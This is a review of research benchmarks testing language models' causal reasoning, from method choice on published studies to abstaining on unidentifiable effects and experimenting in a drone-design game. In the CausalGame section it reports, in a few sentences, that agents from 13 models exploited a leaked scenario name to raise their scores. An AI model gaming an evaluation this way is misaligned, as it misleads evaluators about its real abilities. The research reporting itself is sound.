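Acharya and colleagues tested models on more than 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and invented scenarios. GPT-5-mini scored 82 out of 100 for choosing the right method on both the textbook questions and the invented ones, but only 54 on the published studies. The published studies are probably harder because they have more variables, messier data and more complex designs. Memory may help with textbook examples, since *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that language models have memorised popular benchmarks for causal discovery, but it wouldn't explain the equally high score on invented scenarios.

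On the published studies, OpenAI's o3 named the right outcome in 95% of cases and the right treatment in 83%, but the right controls in only 52%. Models often defaulted to ordinary regression, which can adjust only for variables in the data set. In Card's study, regression would not remove the influence of anything the survey didn't measure. Asking GPT-5-mini to reason in steps or write a program lowered its score for choosing a method on these studies from 61 to between 50 and 54.

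*Causal AI Scientist* describes an agent that uses a decision tree to pick its method and checks the assumptions before calculating. *InterveneBench* (2026) objects that CauSciBench still supplies the data, whereas social scientists must first work out what to assume and what data to look for.

Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, scored the design separately from the arithmetic. Their 174 questions use data from research papers, nearly all in political science, and from textbooks. GPT-5.3 had to name the strategy, the treatment, the outcome, the controls and the type of effect, fill in the details of the design, and then calculate an estimate. It chose the right broad strategy 81.0% of the time, but got the full specification right only 37.9% of the time:

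| Design | What it compares | Right strategy | Full specification right | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 94.0% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a cutoff | 95.5% | 11.4% | 21.0% |
| Instrumental variable | Cases that differ in something that affects the outcome only through the treatment | 86.4% | 36.4% | 50.1% |
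| Adjustment | Cases with the same recorded confounders | 40.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the gap between strategy and full specification comes from terminology. Some studies use a cutoff, such as one that uses close elections in Japan to measure how holding office affects a politician's later results. In 28 of the 44 questions with this design, GPT-5.3 called the result a "local" average effect where the answer key has "conditional". Many researchers also call effects at a cutoff local. Across all designs, 44 answers gave the wrong type of effect, and accepting them would raise the full score to at most 63%.

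Another 24 errors come from one textbook data set about home visits to infants, which GPT-5.3 treated as a randomised trial. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the question caused the mistake. GPT-5.3 may also have memorised that the original programme was a randomised trial. The data set can no longer be treated as one, because statisticians later removed some of the treated children to create confounding.

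GPT-5.3 made a more serious error in 42 answers, where it left out necessary controls. When asked whether quotas for women in parliament affect public health spending, it adjusted for nothing, while the reference analysis adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country. It also missed designs that require knowledge of the subject. To study how having sisters affects men's views on gender roles, researchers used the sex of the next-younger sibling as an instrument because it is roughly random. GPT-5.3 named no instrument and chose adjustment instead.

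These mistakes often made little difference to the final estimate, which fell inside the reference answer's 95% interval in 83% of cases. Only two of the 174 answers indicated a clear effect in the wrong direction. Sawarni and colleagues accept only one design per question, although several may be defensible, so 37.9% probably understates how often the model's design was sound.

### Known traps, misleading names and code

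Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, simulated 75 data sets to test whether models fall into well-known statistical traps. The benchmark, called CausalPitfalls, has six groups of traps. The first includes Simpson's paradox and selection bias, a false pattern that arises because some cases never enter the data. These are the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the ten models:

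| Group of traps | Answering directly | Writing code first |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding and selection bias | 41% | 62% |
| Experiments and interventions | 45% | 52% |
| Counterfactuals | 19% | 17% |
| Effects through intermediate steps | 58% | 50% |
| Causal discovery | 37% | 27% |
| Applying results to other populations or times | 44% | 51% |
| Average | 41% | 43% |

Code helped most with confounding, where adjusting for a recorded variable is largely a calculation. It didn't help o4-mini work out which variable causes which. Code raised GPT-4.1's average from 25% to 37% but lowered Mistral-7B's from 14% to 8%. Mistral-7B is a small model, and its programs often failed.

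Scores also depended on hints. The easiest version of a question names the confounder and mentions Simpson's paradox, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. o4-mini's score fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest without code, and from 57% to 33% with code. The marking may explain some of the decline, because the easier versions list what the answer should include, such as adjusted rates and confidence intervals.

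Misleading names strongly influenced some models. Du and colleagues named a drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and paired each name with data showing the drink was beneficial and data showing it was harmful. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the name but called the drink beneficial every time, so all three models were right in two of the four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini made the same kind of mistake as the models that replaced a story's stated causes with what usually happens.

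### When the data cannot answer

Tests based on published studies rarely show whether a model abstains when it should, because researchers tend to publish questions they can answer. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) found in *CausalDS* that 99.6% of the effects in their real-world sources were identifiable, so they built artificial cases, some of which have no answer.

Leban and colleagues made 953 test scenes. For each one, a program generated a random causal model and a set of records from it, and a language model turned the causal graph into a story. The model under test gets the story and, when the task requires them, the records, but not the equations that generated them. For some important variables, it may get noisy measurements, with the true values for only a small share of the rows. A "realistic" exam uses 100 tasks drawn from these scenes, and a separate hard exam has 200 tasks.

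In one scenario, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Farmers irrigate only if the subsidy is large enough and the soil is permeable. Permeability, which nobody has recorded, also affects erosion directly. The model has to list the variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation, or report that the effect is not identifiable.

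The subsidy is an instrument, but it can identify the effect of irrigation only on fields with permeable soil, because only there can it change whether the farmer irrigates. Suppose that 40% of fields have permeable soil and that irrigation adds 2 tons of erosion per hectare there. Nobody irrigates the other 60%, so the data cannot show what irrigation would do to them. The average effect across all fields would be 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 tons per hectare if irrigation added nothing on those other fields, but 0.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8 tons if it added 5. The correct answer is therefore that the average effect is not identifiable.

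GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave this answer in all three runs, while seven of the twelve models were wrong every time. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed the effects were linear, which the story does not state. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy might identify only a local effect, but guessed that the question came from a course or data set that expected a simpler answer. The guess had some basis, since CLadder's drug-trial items do treat the ratio from an instrument as the effect of the drug. The ratio would be right here if irrigation had the same effect on every field, but nothing in the story supports that assumption.

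Across both exams, models wrongly treated an effect as identifiable 796 times, and 502 of these errors came from scenes built around an instrument. Models also wrongly treated effects as unidentifiable, mostly when a confounder was hidden but a recorded intermediate step still made the effect identifiable. Some models stopped once they noticed the hidden confounder.

When asked to draw the graph, the models got it exactly right in 606 of 612 attempts, so misreading the story does not explain these errors.

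### How a score of 0.278 fits a pass rate of 82.4%

When CausalDS first appeared in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the realistic exam with an overall score of 0.278 and a pass rate of 82.4%, according to the AI Accelerator Institute (2026). The two figures are compatible because the overall score measures loss, so lower is better, and covers more than the pass rate does. For the realistic exam, it is approximately:

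score = 0.34 × (1 − pass rate) + 0.39 × numerical loss + 0.27 × graph loss

Each task type's weight is its share of the tasks. The pass rate covers questions with a definite right answer, such as whether an effect is positive, and decisions about whether to abstain. The numerical loss covers estimates and intervals, and the graph loss covers sets of arrows or variables. With these weights, a pass rate of 82.4% adds 0.34 × 0.176 = 0.06 to the score. Nearly every model has a graph loss of about zero, so the other 0.22 came from numerical errors. GPT-5.5 had the same pass rate but a score of 0.561, because its numerical errors were much larger.

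The current version includes newer models and averages three runs for each. The last column covers the tasks on which the model should have abstained or did abstain:

| Model, realistic exam | Overall score | Pass rate | Numerical loss | Right about abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.211 | 96.1% | 0.507 | 95.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.268 | 72.8% | 0.454 | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.275 | 78.7% | 0.525 | 59.2% |
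| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.294 | 68.6% | 0.501 | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.354 | 81.4% | 0.747 | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.560 | 81.0% | 1.308 | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.662 | 59.2% | 1.352 | 29.1% |

GPT-6 Astra leads because it abstains when it should. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, has a lower numerical loss but answered in more than half the cases where it should have declined. Safety filters blocked some of Claude Fable 5.1's answers, which lowered its pass rate. The ranking from second to seventh place is uncertain because there were only 100 tasks.

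The order changes on the hard exam, where most tasks involve very noisy measurements. GLM 5.3 leads with 0.559 (lower is better). GPT-6 Astra still has the highest pass rate (90.4%), but it comes fourth with 0.733 because its intervals are weak.

### Estimates and their uncertainty

A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. Across both exams, the models' intervals for causal effects did so only 39% of the time. They did so 79% of the time when the data recorded every variable directly and 29% of the time when the measurements were noisiest.

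CausalDS calculates the penalty for an interval by adding its width to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true effect, then dividing the total by one plus the size of the effect. In one scene, the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 gave an interval from about −0.048 to 0.013. The width is 0.061 and the miss is 0.073, so the penalty is (0.061 + 40 × 0.073) / 1.121 = 2.66. A much wider interval from −0.2 to 0.1 would have had a penalty of 0.27 because it contains the true effect.

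Leban and colleagues conclude that nearly three quarters of the intervals that missed were centred in about the right place but were too narrow. Those misses would then be statistical failures, since the causal plan and the estimate were both sound. But their standard for an acceptable estimate is lenient when effects are small, because it also divides the estimate's error by one plus the size of the effect. Fable's estimate in this scene was about −0.017, a seventh of the true effect, and it still counted as acceptable. So some of these misses involve poor estimates as well as overconfidence.

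Even a good causal plan can produce an unstable estimate. In another scene, almost everyone at one end of the confounder's range received the treatment and almost nobody at the other end did, which left few comparable cases. The true effect was 0.42, but different ways of adjusting for the confounder gave estimates from 0.11 to 0.82. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs. CausalDS treats this effect as identifiable because the graph allows it, but a cautious analyst might have declined to give a number.

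Models can also mistake chance for a causal pattern. Du and colleagues gave models real data on Dutch research grants and asked whether the data showed bias in favour of men. Every model tested either attributed the difference in success rates to gender or invoked Simpson's paradox. A careful analysis found no statistical evidence of bias within any discipline, and women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive ones.

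### Correct assumptions with wrong frequencies

People often ask a model about risks and treatments without giving it any data, so it must rely on frequencies it has learned from text. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* compared models' answers with ten sources of US statistics on subjects like diabetes, drug use, income and crime. One method was to ask a model the same question many times, such as whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, and compare the share of "yes" answers with the true share.

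The models performed poorly overall. This method may underrate them, because a model that knew the true share was 20% could sensibly answer "no" every time. But if a model really does have the wrong frequencies, correct causal assumptions may not save it. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points among severely ill patients and lowers it by 10 among mildly ill ones. If half of all patients are severely ill, giving everyone the drug changes the recovery rate by:

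0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = +5 points

A model might have the right graph and know both effects, but believe that only 20% of patients are severely ill. It would then calculate:

0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4 points

It would wrongly conclude that giving everyone the drug does more harm than good. Some wrong frequencies don't affect the conclusion. In the original hospital example, the drug adds ten points in both groups, so its average effect is the same whatever the share of severely ill patients.

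### Causal, statistical and technical errors

Leban and colleagues sorted the failures in CausalDS by type. Across both exams, 43% were reasoning errors, mostly about whether an effect was identifiable. Another 52% were bad estimates, intervals or predictions, and 5% were technical failures that left no usable answer. A bad estimate could also result from a bad causal plan, so the researchers read the plans that eight leading models stated at the start. When one of these models got an identifiable effect badly wrong, its initial plan suited the graph in 94% of cases.

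Technical failures usually did not persist across runs. Among tasks where a model had at least one technical failure, only 8% had one in all three runs, compared with 36% for reasoning errors and 52% for statistical errors.

This breakdown probably understates how much causal knowledge matters in practice, because the stories in CausalDS describe every arrow in the graph. In a real study, the analyst has to decide what affects what, and models often seem to miss necessary controls at that stage, judging by their answers to the questions from published studies.

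CausalDS also has the newest models of these benchmarks. Sawarni and colleagues tested only GPT-5.3, while the OpenAI models in CauSciBench go up to o3 and GPT-5-mini. For three families of models, CausalDS allows a comparison between generations:

| Older → newer model | Median numerical error, realistic exam | Right about abstaining, realistic exam | Right about abstaining, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
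| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6 Astra | 0.223 → 0.084 | 72.5% → 95.8% | 72.7% → 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.186 → 0.103 | 60.4% → 52.1% | 56.8% → 84.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 → Kimi K3 | 0.186 → 0.099 | 54.6% → 34.4% | 74.2% → 48.6% |

All three newer models made smaller numerical errors on the realistic exam, but only GPT-6 Astra was better at judging when to abstain on both exams, and Kimi K3 was worse on both. Good judgement did not require long answers, since GPT-6 Astra used about 5,000 tokens per task on the realistic exam, while GLM 5.3 used about 236,000.

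## Whether agents can find causes by experiment

An agent that can run experiments can collect data that its records lack. An agent that only watches two lamps can't tell whether lamp Y copies lamp X or a hidden coin flip sets both, but it can nearly settle the question by switching X on ten times and checking whether Y lights each time. The theorems about observational data therefore can't explain the failures of an agent that is free to act. Such an agent can still fail by choosing tests that would give the same result whichever explanation is true, or by misreading the results. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can learn a testing routine by imitation, but researchers have also had language models devise their own tests of unfamiliar systems.

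### What switches on the machine

Psychologists study causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, introduced it with David Sobel in 2000 to test young children. The learner must work out which objects are blickets and, in some versions, whether one blicket is enough to light the machine or all of them must be present.

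Suppose two of four objects, A to D, are blickets, and the machine lights up either for any blicket or only when both are on it. Six possible pairs and two possible rules make twelve explanations. Putting A on the machine alone lights it under only three of them, so if the machine stays dark, nine remain. Putting A and B on together lights it under six, so either result rules out half the explanations. Testing objects one at a time, as most people would at first, never lights the machine if it needs both blickets.

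Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave a four-object version to 306 adults and six language models. Gopnik is one of the co-authors. A third of the adults ran their own tests, and the models did the same. These are the shares that identified both the objects and the rule, calculated from the numbers of solved cases:

| | Any blicket is enough | All blickets needed |
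|---|---|---|
| Adults running their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 46% | 4% |

On these figures, GPT-5 beat the average adult, although Samiei and colleagues describe it as close to the adults. When it solved the harder problems, it used about as many tests as successful adults did (10.4 against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues also report that strong models generally remain below the "top" human explorers, but they define that group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it. GPT-5's lead is uncertain because the model results come from only 24 trials per rule (six arrangements, each repeated four times). The other five models did no better than the average adult when all the blickets were needed,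 and four of them did much worse.

The adults who ran their own tests did better than those who only watched. Under the harder rule, 69% of them identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests, and only 12% identified the right objects. Planning an experiment evidently helps little if you don't see its results.

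In earlier studies where participants only watched, young children recognised more readily than adults that all the blickets were needed. Children also explore thoroughly when they can act. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), they took about 12 actions on average under either rule. The researchers did not ask the children to name the rule, because it is hard to get a meaningful answer from a child. These results therefore don't show whether children would beat GPT-5.

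Language models have improved quickly at this task. When *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM the children's version in words, neither could work out the causal structure. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), Google's LaMDA did worse on causal reasoning than on any other kind of task. The researchers suggested that discovering new causes might require exploring the real world and not just learning from language. But GPT-5 solved 46 of the 48 problems it was given in Samiei and colleagues' study.

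### Passing on knowledge and discovering it

Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and a colleague argued in 2024 that language models are a technology for "cultural transmission", which collects what people have discovered and passes it on, as writing and libraries do. On this view, a model can pass on the fact that smoking causes cancer because people discovered it, but discovering something new requires going into the world to test ideas, as children do. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), Gopnik returns to the theme with three stories. One is about stone soup, the folk tale in which a traveller promises to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour.

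The blicket results are evidence against a strong version of this argument. Nobody had written down which objects would light the machine in a given trial, so GPT-5 could not have looked up the answer. It may have learned how to test objects from published studies, but people also learn experimental methods from others.

These experiments don't rule out a weaker version of the claim that current AI lacks causal reasoning. Real discovery often requires thinking of a kind of rule that isn't on a list, but Samiei and colleagues' participants picked the rule from a list of two, and in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) told their agents both rules at the start. Alderete and colleagues therefore built versions of the task in which the rule changes partway through, the order of the objects matters, or the machine works only some of the time.

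Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given two kinds of help. One was a plan to test single objects, then combinations, and then evaluate and verify its hypothesis. The other was a set of monitors. When a second model judged that a rule had worked for a while and then stopped, the agent received a new objective beginning "The causal rule appears to have changed". The plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy when the rule changed. The monitors helped the agent notice the change and avoid committing to the old rule.

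The result shows the model could investigate a change once alerted to one, but the researchers had supplied the idea the agent was supposed to think of. They also wrote monitors for order and for unreliable machines, and in those versions the extra help made no reliable difference.

A learner can consider the right explanation and still fail to test it. If someone suspects that A and B are both needed and keeps putting both on the machine, the machine will light up every time, even if A alone is enough. Trying A without B could prove the suspicion wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the habit of choosing tests that can't do this, called confirmation bias, in language models. It uses larger sets of objects and has the model alternate between guesses and tests for 45 turns, so that researchers can compare each test with the guess before it.

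### Designing drones from misleading records

The standard blicket machine is reliable, and the learner can see everything that affects it. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) hides some of the causes, makes outcomes partly random and gives agents misleading records to start from.

The agent designs a drone by choosing how much armour, from 0 to 50, to put on each of seven parts: engine, wings, body, cockpit, antenna, camera and gun. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, and it learns which ones survived and some of the conditions they met. It then submits a final design and a short report explaining the choice. 1,000 drones fly with that design, and in most scenarios the agent wins if at least 75% of them survive. A structural causal model that the agent can't see determines what happens to each drone.

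In the antenna scenarios, storms damage the antenna, while a working antenna emits a signal that helps enemies find the drone. The main equations are:

- antenna health = max(0, 50 − damage + min(3.5 × armour, 0.8 × damage))
- chance of detection with a working antenna = base rate + 0.75 × health / 50
- chance of detection with a dead antenna = 0.3 × base rate

Suppose a storm does 60 points of damage and the base rate is 20%. Without armour, the antenna is destroyed and the chance of detection falls to 6%. With 10 points of armour, the antenna has 25 points of health left and the chance of detection is 57.5%. With 20 points, it has 38 left and the chance is 77%. The best design therefore puts no armour on the antenna, and about 82% of such drones survive.

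The records suggest the opposite because they show damage only on drones that came back. Most of those have broken antennas, so more antenna armour looks like the obvious repair, even though that damage is harmless. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), from the university that led the work, compares this selection bias to a story from the Second World War. Analysts were tempted to reinforce bombers where the returning planes had bullet holes, until the statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that planes hit elsewhere had not returned.

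Another group of scenarios has a hidden confounder. In the 1850s, William Farr found that Londoners living on higher ground were less likely to die of cholera and concluded that altitude protected them, but the cause was contaminated water lower down. In the game, drones fail more often at low altitude because electromagnetic interference is stronger there. A better engine doesn't help, so the agent has to add shielding and choose a signal filter from five optional modules, which brings survival to about 80%.

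### One agent that found the cause and one that did not

Chen and colleagues describe an antenna game in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, worked out the mechanism. After reading the records of 29 flights, it guessed that more antenna armour would help and raised the armour from 10 to 20, but only 6 of 10 drones survived. It then considered that the antenna itself might be giving the drones away and set the armour to 0, and 17 of 20 survived. It submitted a design with no antenna armour, and 82.5% of the final fleet survived.

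MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from another developer, started with records of 35 flights with antenna armour of 5. It found that enemies hit drones only in light winds, a useful clue because strong winds destroy antennas. But it concluded that the antenna needed more protection. With antenna armour of 15, 9 of 20 drones survived. It then added armour to the camera and gun, and 12 of 30 survived. Its final design had antenna armour of 10, double the original, and 53.2% survived.

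Both agents started with the same wrong idea and got bad results from their first test. Only GPT-OSS-120B treated those results as evidence against the idea. Its evidence was still weak, because if antenna armour made no difference, a gap as large as that between 6 in 10 and 17 in 20 would occur by chance about one time in seven. Its conclusion was reasonable because there was a plausible mechanism, and the knowledge that antennas emit signals came from its training, not from the survival counts. Knowledge learned from others can therefore be part of discovery.

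### Results for 30 models

Chen and colleagues ran 30 models three times on each of 14 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, 68.0%, while the best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 49.5%, which is about what the starting design achieves unchanged.

The overall averages hide large differences between scenarios:

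| Model | Antenna (6 scenarios) | Interference (6) | Conditions change before the final test (2) | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 70% | 29% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 81% | 68% | 28% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 66% | 30% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 79% | 64% | 28% | 65.4% |
| Average of 30 models | 72% | 63% | 29% | 62.1% |

On the antenna problems, the best models come close to the stated optimum of about 82%. In one variant, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6%, so the true optimum there must be higher than 82%.

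The fourth column lowers every model's average, and it probably doesn't measure causal reasoning. In one of its two scenarios, storms are common while the agent explores but much rarer in the final test, so the design that works best during exploration works badly in the test. The published prompts give no warning of this change, and the agent can't discover it by experiment because it happens only after exploration ends. Without the column's two scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 would average 74.4% and GPT-5.5 at high effort 74.3%.

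The interference scenarios are better evidence of a weakness. Models averaged 63%, well below the optimum of 80%, although they could have tried all five modules using only half their batches. In four of these six scenarios, setting all armour to the maximum would have won, with about 78% survival, so an agent could win those games without understanding interference.

Chen and colleagues found that replacing the misleading records with balanced ones raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%, closing about half the gap to the optimum. Withholding the records raised survival by about four percentage points in both groups of scenarios, so models would have done better to ignore them and rely on their own experiments. The survival rates of an agent's own batches are not subject to the bias in the records, because the agent chose the design.

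In most runs, the models alternated between reasoning and calling a few fixed tools. Switching to OpenCode, a coding agent that also lets a model write and run programs and keep organised notes, raised the survival rate of five models by 6.9 points on average. GPT-5.2 gained 13.9 points, which would take it to about 71%, above the best model in the main results.

### More reasoning, similar scores

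GPT-5.5 scored 66.8%, 67.8% and 65.4% at three increasing levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 58.7% without extended reasoning and 59.1% with it. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so Chen and colleagues conclude that more reasoning compute brought no reliable benefit.

This is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it seems, because GPT-5.5 had almost nothing left to gain on the antenna problems and could not have inferred an unannounced change in the weather by reasoning. As effort increased, it won four, then five, then six of the 14 scenarios, though with only three runs of each, this could be chance. The interference scenarios did leave room for improvement, and its scores on them were 66%, 68% and 64% as effort increased.

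Reasoning also can't make up for a lack of data. Even if an agent used its whole budget to compare two designs, with 100 drones each, it could not reliably tell a survival rate of 82% from one of 75%, because chance alone typically produces a difference of about six points.

### Whether the agents understood why they won

Three language models graded the agents' reports. On each causal criterion, such as identifying the true mechanism, 5% to 7% of sessions earned full marks and about 90% earned none. Agents did much better at citing experimental results.

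The causal grades seem to measure something real. Among sessions where 75% to 85% of the drones survived during exploration, agents with causal credit did 3 points better in the final test than in exploration, while those without it did 4.5 points worse. An agent that has found the mechanism is less likely to be misled by one lucky batch.

The low rate itself is less certain. The graders' agreement was 0.61 to 0.64 on the causal criteria and 0.85 to 0.89 on the others, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the large number of zeros. But in one of the three sample sessions whose grades they print, the grader gave no causal credit because it had no description of the true mechanism to compare the report with. If this happened often, the grades understate what the agents understood.

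Chen and colleagues also checked which designs the agents tried in the antenna scenarios. In 9.7% of sessions, the agent clearly failed to use its evidence: it tried low antenna armour during exploration and then submitted a design with at least 10 points. Claude Opus 4.5 did this once after seeing 70% of its drones survive with armour of 5. More often, in 74.4% of sessions, the agent tried no more than two values for at least one part. Chen and colleagues count this as too little exploration, but a careful experimenter would also hold some parts fixed while changing another.

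In early runs, the software accidentally revealed the scenario's name, and agents from 13 models sometimes found it. In runs where they did, survival was 18.5 points higher on average than after Chen and colleagues closed the leak. Looking for the name was a form of cheating, but the gain also suggests that many agents could solve the problem once they knew what sort of trap to expect, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could investigate a changed rule once something had alerted it.

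### What the drone scores can be compared with

CausalGame scores correlate only weakly, mostly below 0.35, with scores on tests of coding, general knowledge and long tasks. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that causal thinking is a separate ability. Scores in the game's two formats, one with tools and one with code written in a single turn, correlate at 0.65, so the results aren't just noise. However, in scenarios with changing conditions, an agent can score worse because it learned the exploration conditions well, which would weaken the correlation with general ability.

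Chen and colleagues did not test people on the game, so it is unclear how hard it is. Scientists given 200 drones and the same misleading records might score 80% or 60%. The study includes models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than GPT-5.5 at recognising unidentifiable effects in CausalDS.

Other interactive tests also let agents choose their experiments. BoxingGym (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents design experiments and build models to explain the results, while NewtonBench (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they discover scientific laws. DiscoveryWorld (Jansen and colleagues, 2024) is a virtual environment for scientific discovery. According to Chen and colleagues, none of the three deliberately includes selection bias or hidden confounders. A high score on them would show that an agent can find a relationship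 through well-chosen experiments, but not that it would notice misleading data.

### Experiments in real laboratories

Unlike a game, a real laboratory has no causal model written in advance by designers, so an AI system that makes a discovery there can't have got it from them. Several groups reported such systems in 2026. The amount of causal inference the AI did varies, because laboratory equipment and procedures can rule out some alternative explanations. For example, if a robot adds a compound to some samples and not to otherwise identical ones, this removes most confounders, and a simple comparison gives the compound's effect.

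Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology connected language models and automated reasoning to a laboratory robot called Eve. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes how the system proposed hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designed experiments to test them, interpreted the results and used them to refine its ideas. Gopnik attributes this full cycle to children and scientists. But the researchers had given the system data on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with the results of earlier studies. Yeast is also among the best understood organisms, so the system started with good information about possible causes. Ross King, the study's senior author, still leaves it to people to set research priorities and interpret the wider meaning of the results.

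Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes a system that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and uses the results to plan the next round. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that, in a search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin, the system initially identified some as better than earlier ones. Adding a control showed that they did not really recognise the target. The system therefore changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

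The control was the crucial causal step, since it separated recognition of myoglobin from anything else that could produce the same signal. It is unclear from 张's account whether the system or a researcher thought of adding it. If the system did, it avoided the sort of mistake most agents made in the drone game. Otherwise, its contribution was to revise its rules after a researcher had exposed the error. People also review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robot.

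Anthropic's work on protein design produced the clearest numbers but required less causal inference. Claude designed small proteins to bind to chosen targets, and two outside companies made and measured them. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Claude chose and ran existing specialist models, which did much of the design work. Measuring binding was enough to show that the designs worked, so nobody needed to infer a hidden cause. The results are strong evidence that an AI system can produce useful results in biology, but they provide little evidence about whether it can work out why an experiment failed.

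These systems also depend on people to keep the equipment running, as Sisson (2026) describes in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. In their review *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing problems and to critical judgement. Those two tasks include much of what the drone game tests, such as asking which cases are missing from the records.

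*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". In mathematics, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and check each one at almost no cost, but a biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Zitnik proposes that AI systems keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. If the record also included who proposed each hypothesis and control, readers could see how much of the causal reasoning the AI had done.

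## What a causal deficit would do to the returns on compute

A weakness in causal reasoning could affect the returns to compute in four ways, and each would leave its own pattern in the results:

| Possibility | What would happen as compute grows |
|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | Scores level off in nearly every field, because nearly all valuable work needs the missing ability |
| Slower slope | Causal scores keep rising, but each gain takes far more compute than a similar gain elsewhere |
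| Bottleneck | Scores level off on tasks that need the ability and keep rising on the rest |
| Replacement | The model alone stays weak at causal problems but does well with a statistics program, a laboratory or reports of past trials |

If a model improves slowly enough with more compute, it can look as though it has stopped improving. Suppose a model gets 40% of causal steps wrong, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the remaining errors. Two such increases would lower the error rate only to about 32%, and halving it would take between six and seven. Scores can also level off because of mistakes in the test. If one in ten answers in the key is wrong, even a perfect reasoner will score 90%.

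Results so far are evidence against a hard limit on every causal ability. The best score on CLadder rose from 62% to over 90% in three years, and Astorga and colleagues' small model was still improving after 583,000 practice questions. Both tests supply the causal information, but in the drone game agents had to find the causes themselves, and extra reasoning effort made no reliable difference.

### A causal step stuck at 60%

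The figures in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Every task has an ordinary part, which improves with compute. Some tasks also have a causal step, which succeeds 60% of the time however large the model is. If the two parts succeed independently, the chance of completing a task that needs both is the product of the two rates:

| Success on the ordinary part | Tasks that need both parts | Average if a tenth of tasks need the causal step | Average if half do |
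|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 48% | 40% |
| 80% | 48% | 77% | 64% |
| 99% | 59% | 95% | 79% |
| 100% | 60% | 96% | 80% |

If a tenth of tasks need the causal step, the average climbs to 95%, and most people would call the test nearly solved. As the average rises, causal tasks account for a larger share of all failures, from 13% in the first row to 82% when the ordinary part succeeds 99% of the time.

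A causal weakness does more damage when tasks depend on each other. Suppose a project has 20 tasks, two of which include a causal step, and fails if any task fails. If the ordinary part of each task succeeds 99% of the time and each causal step succeeds 60% of the time, the project succeeds 0.99²⁰ × 0.6² = 29% of the time. Without the causal weakness, it would succeed 82% of the time.

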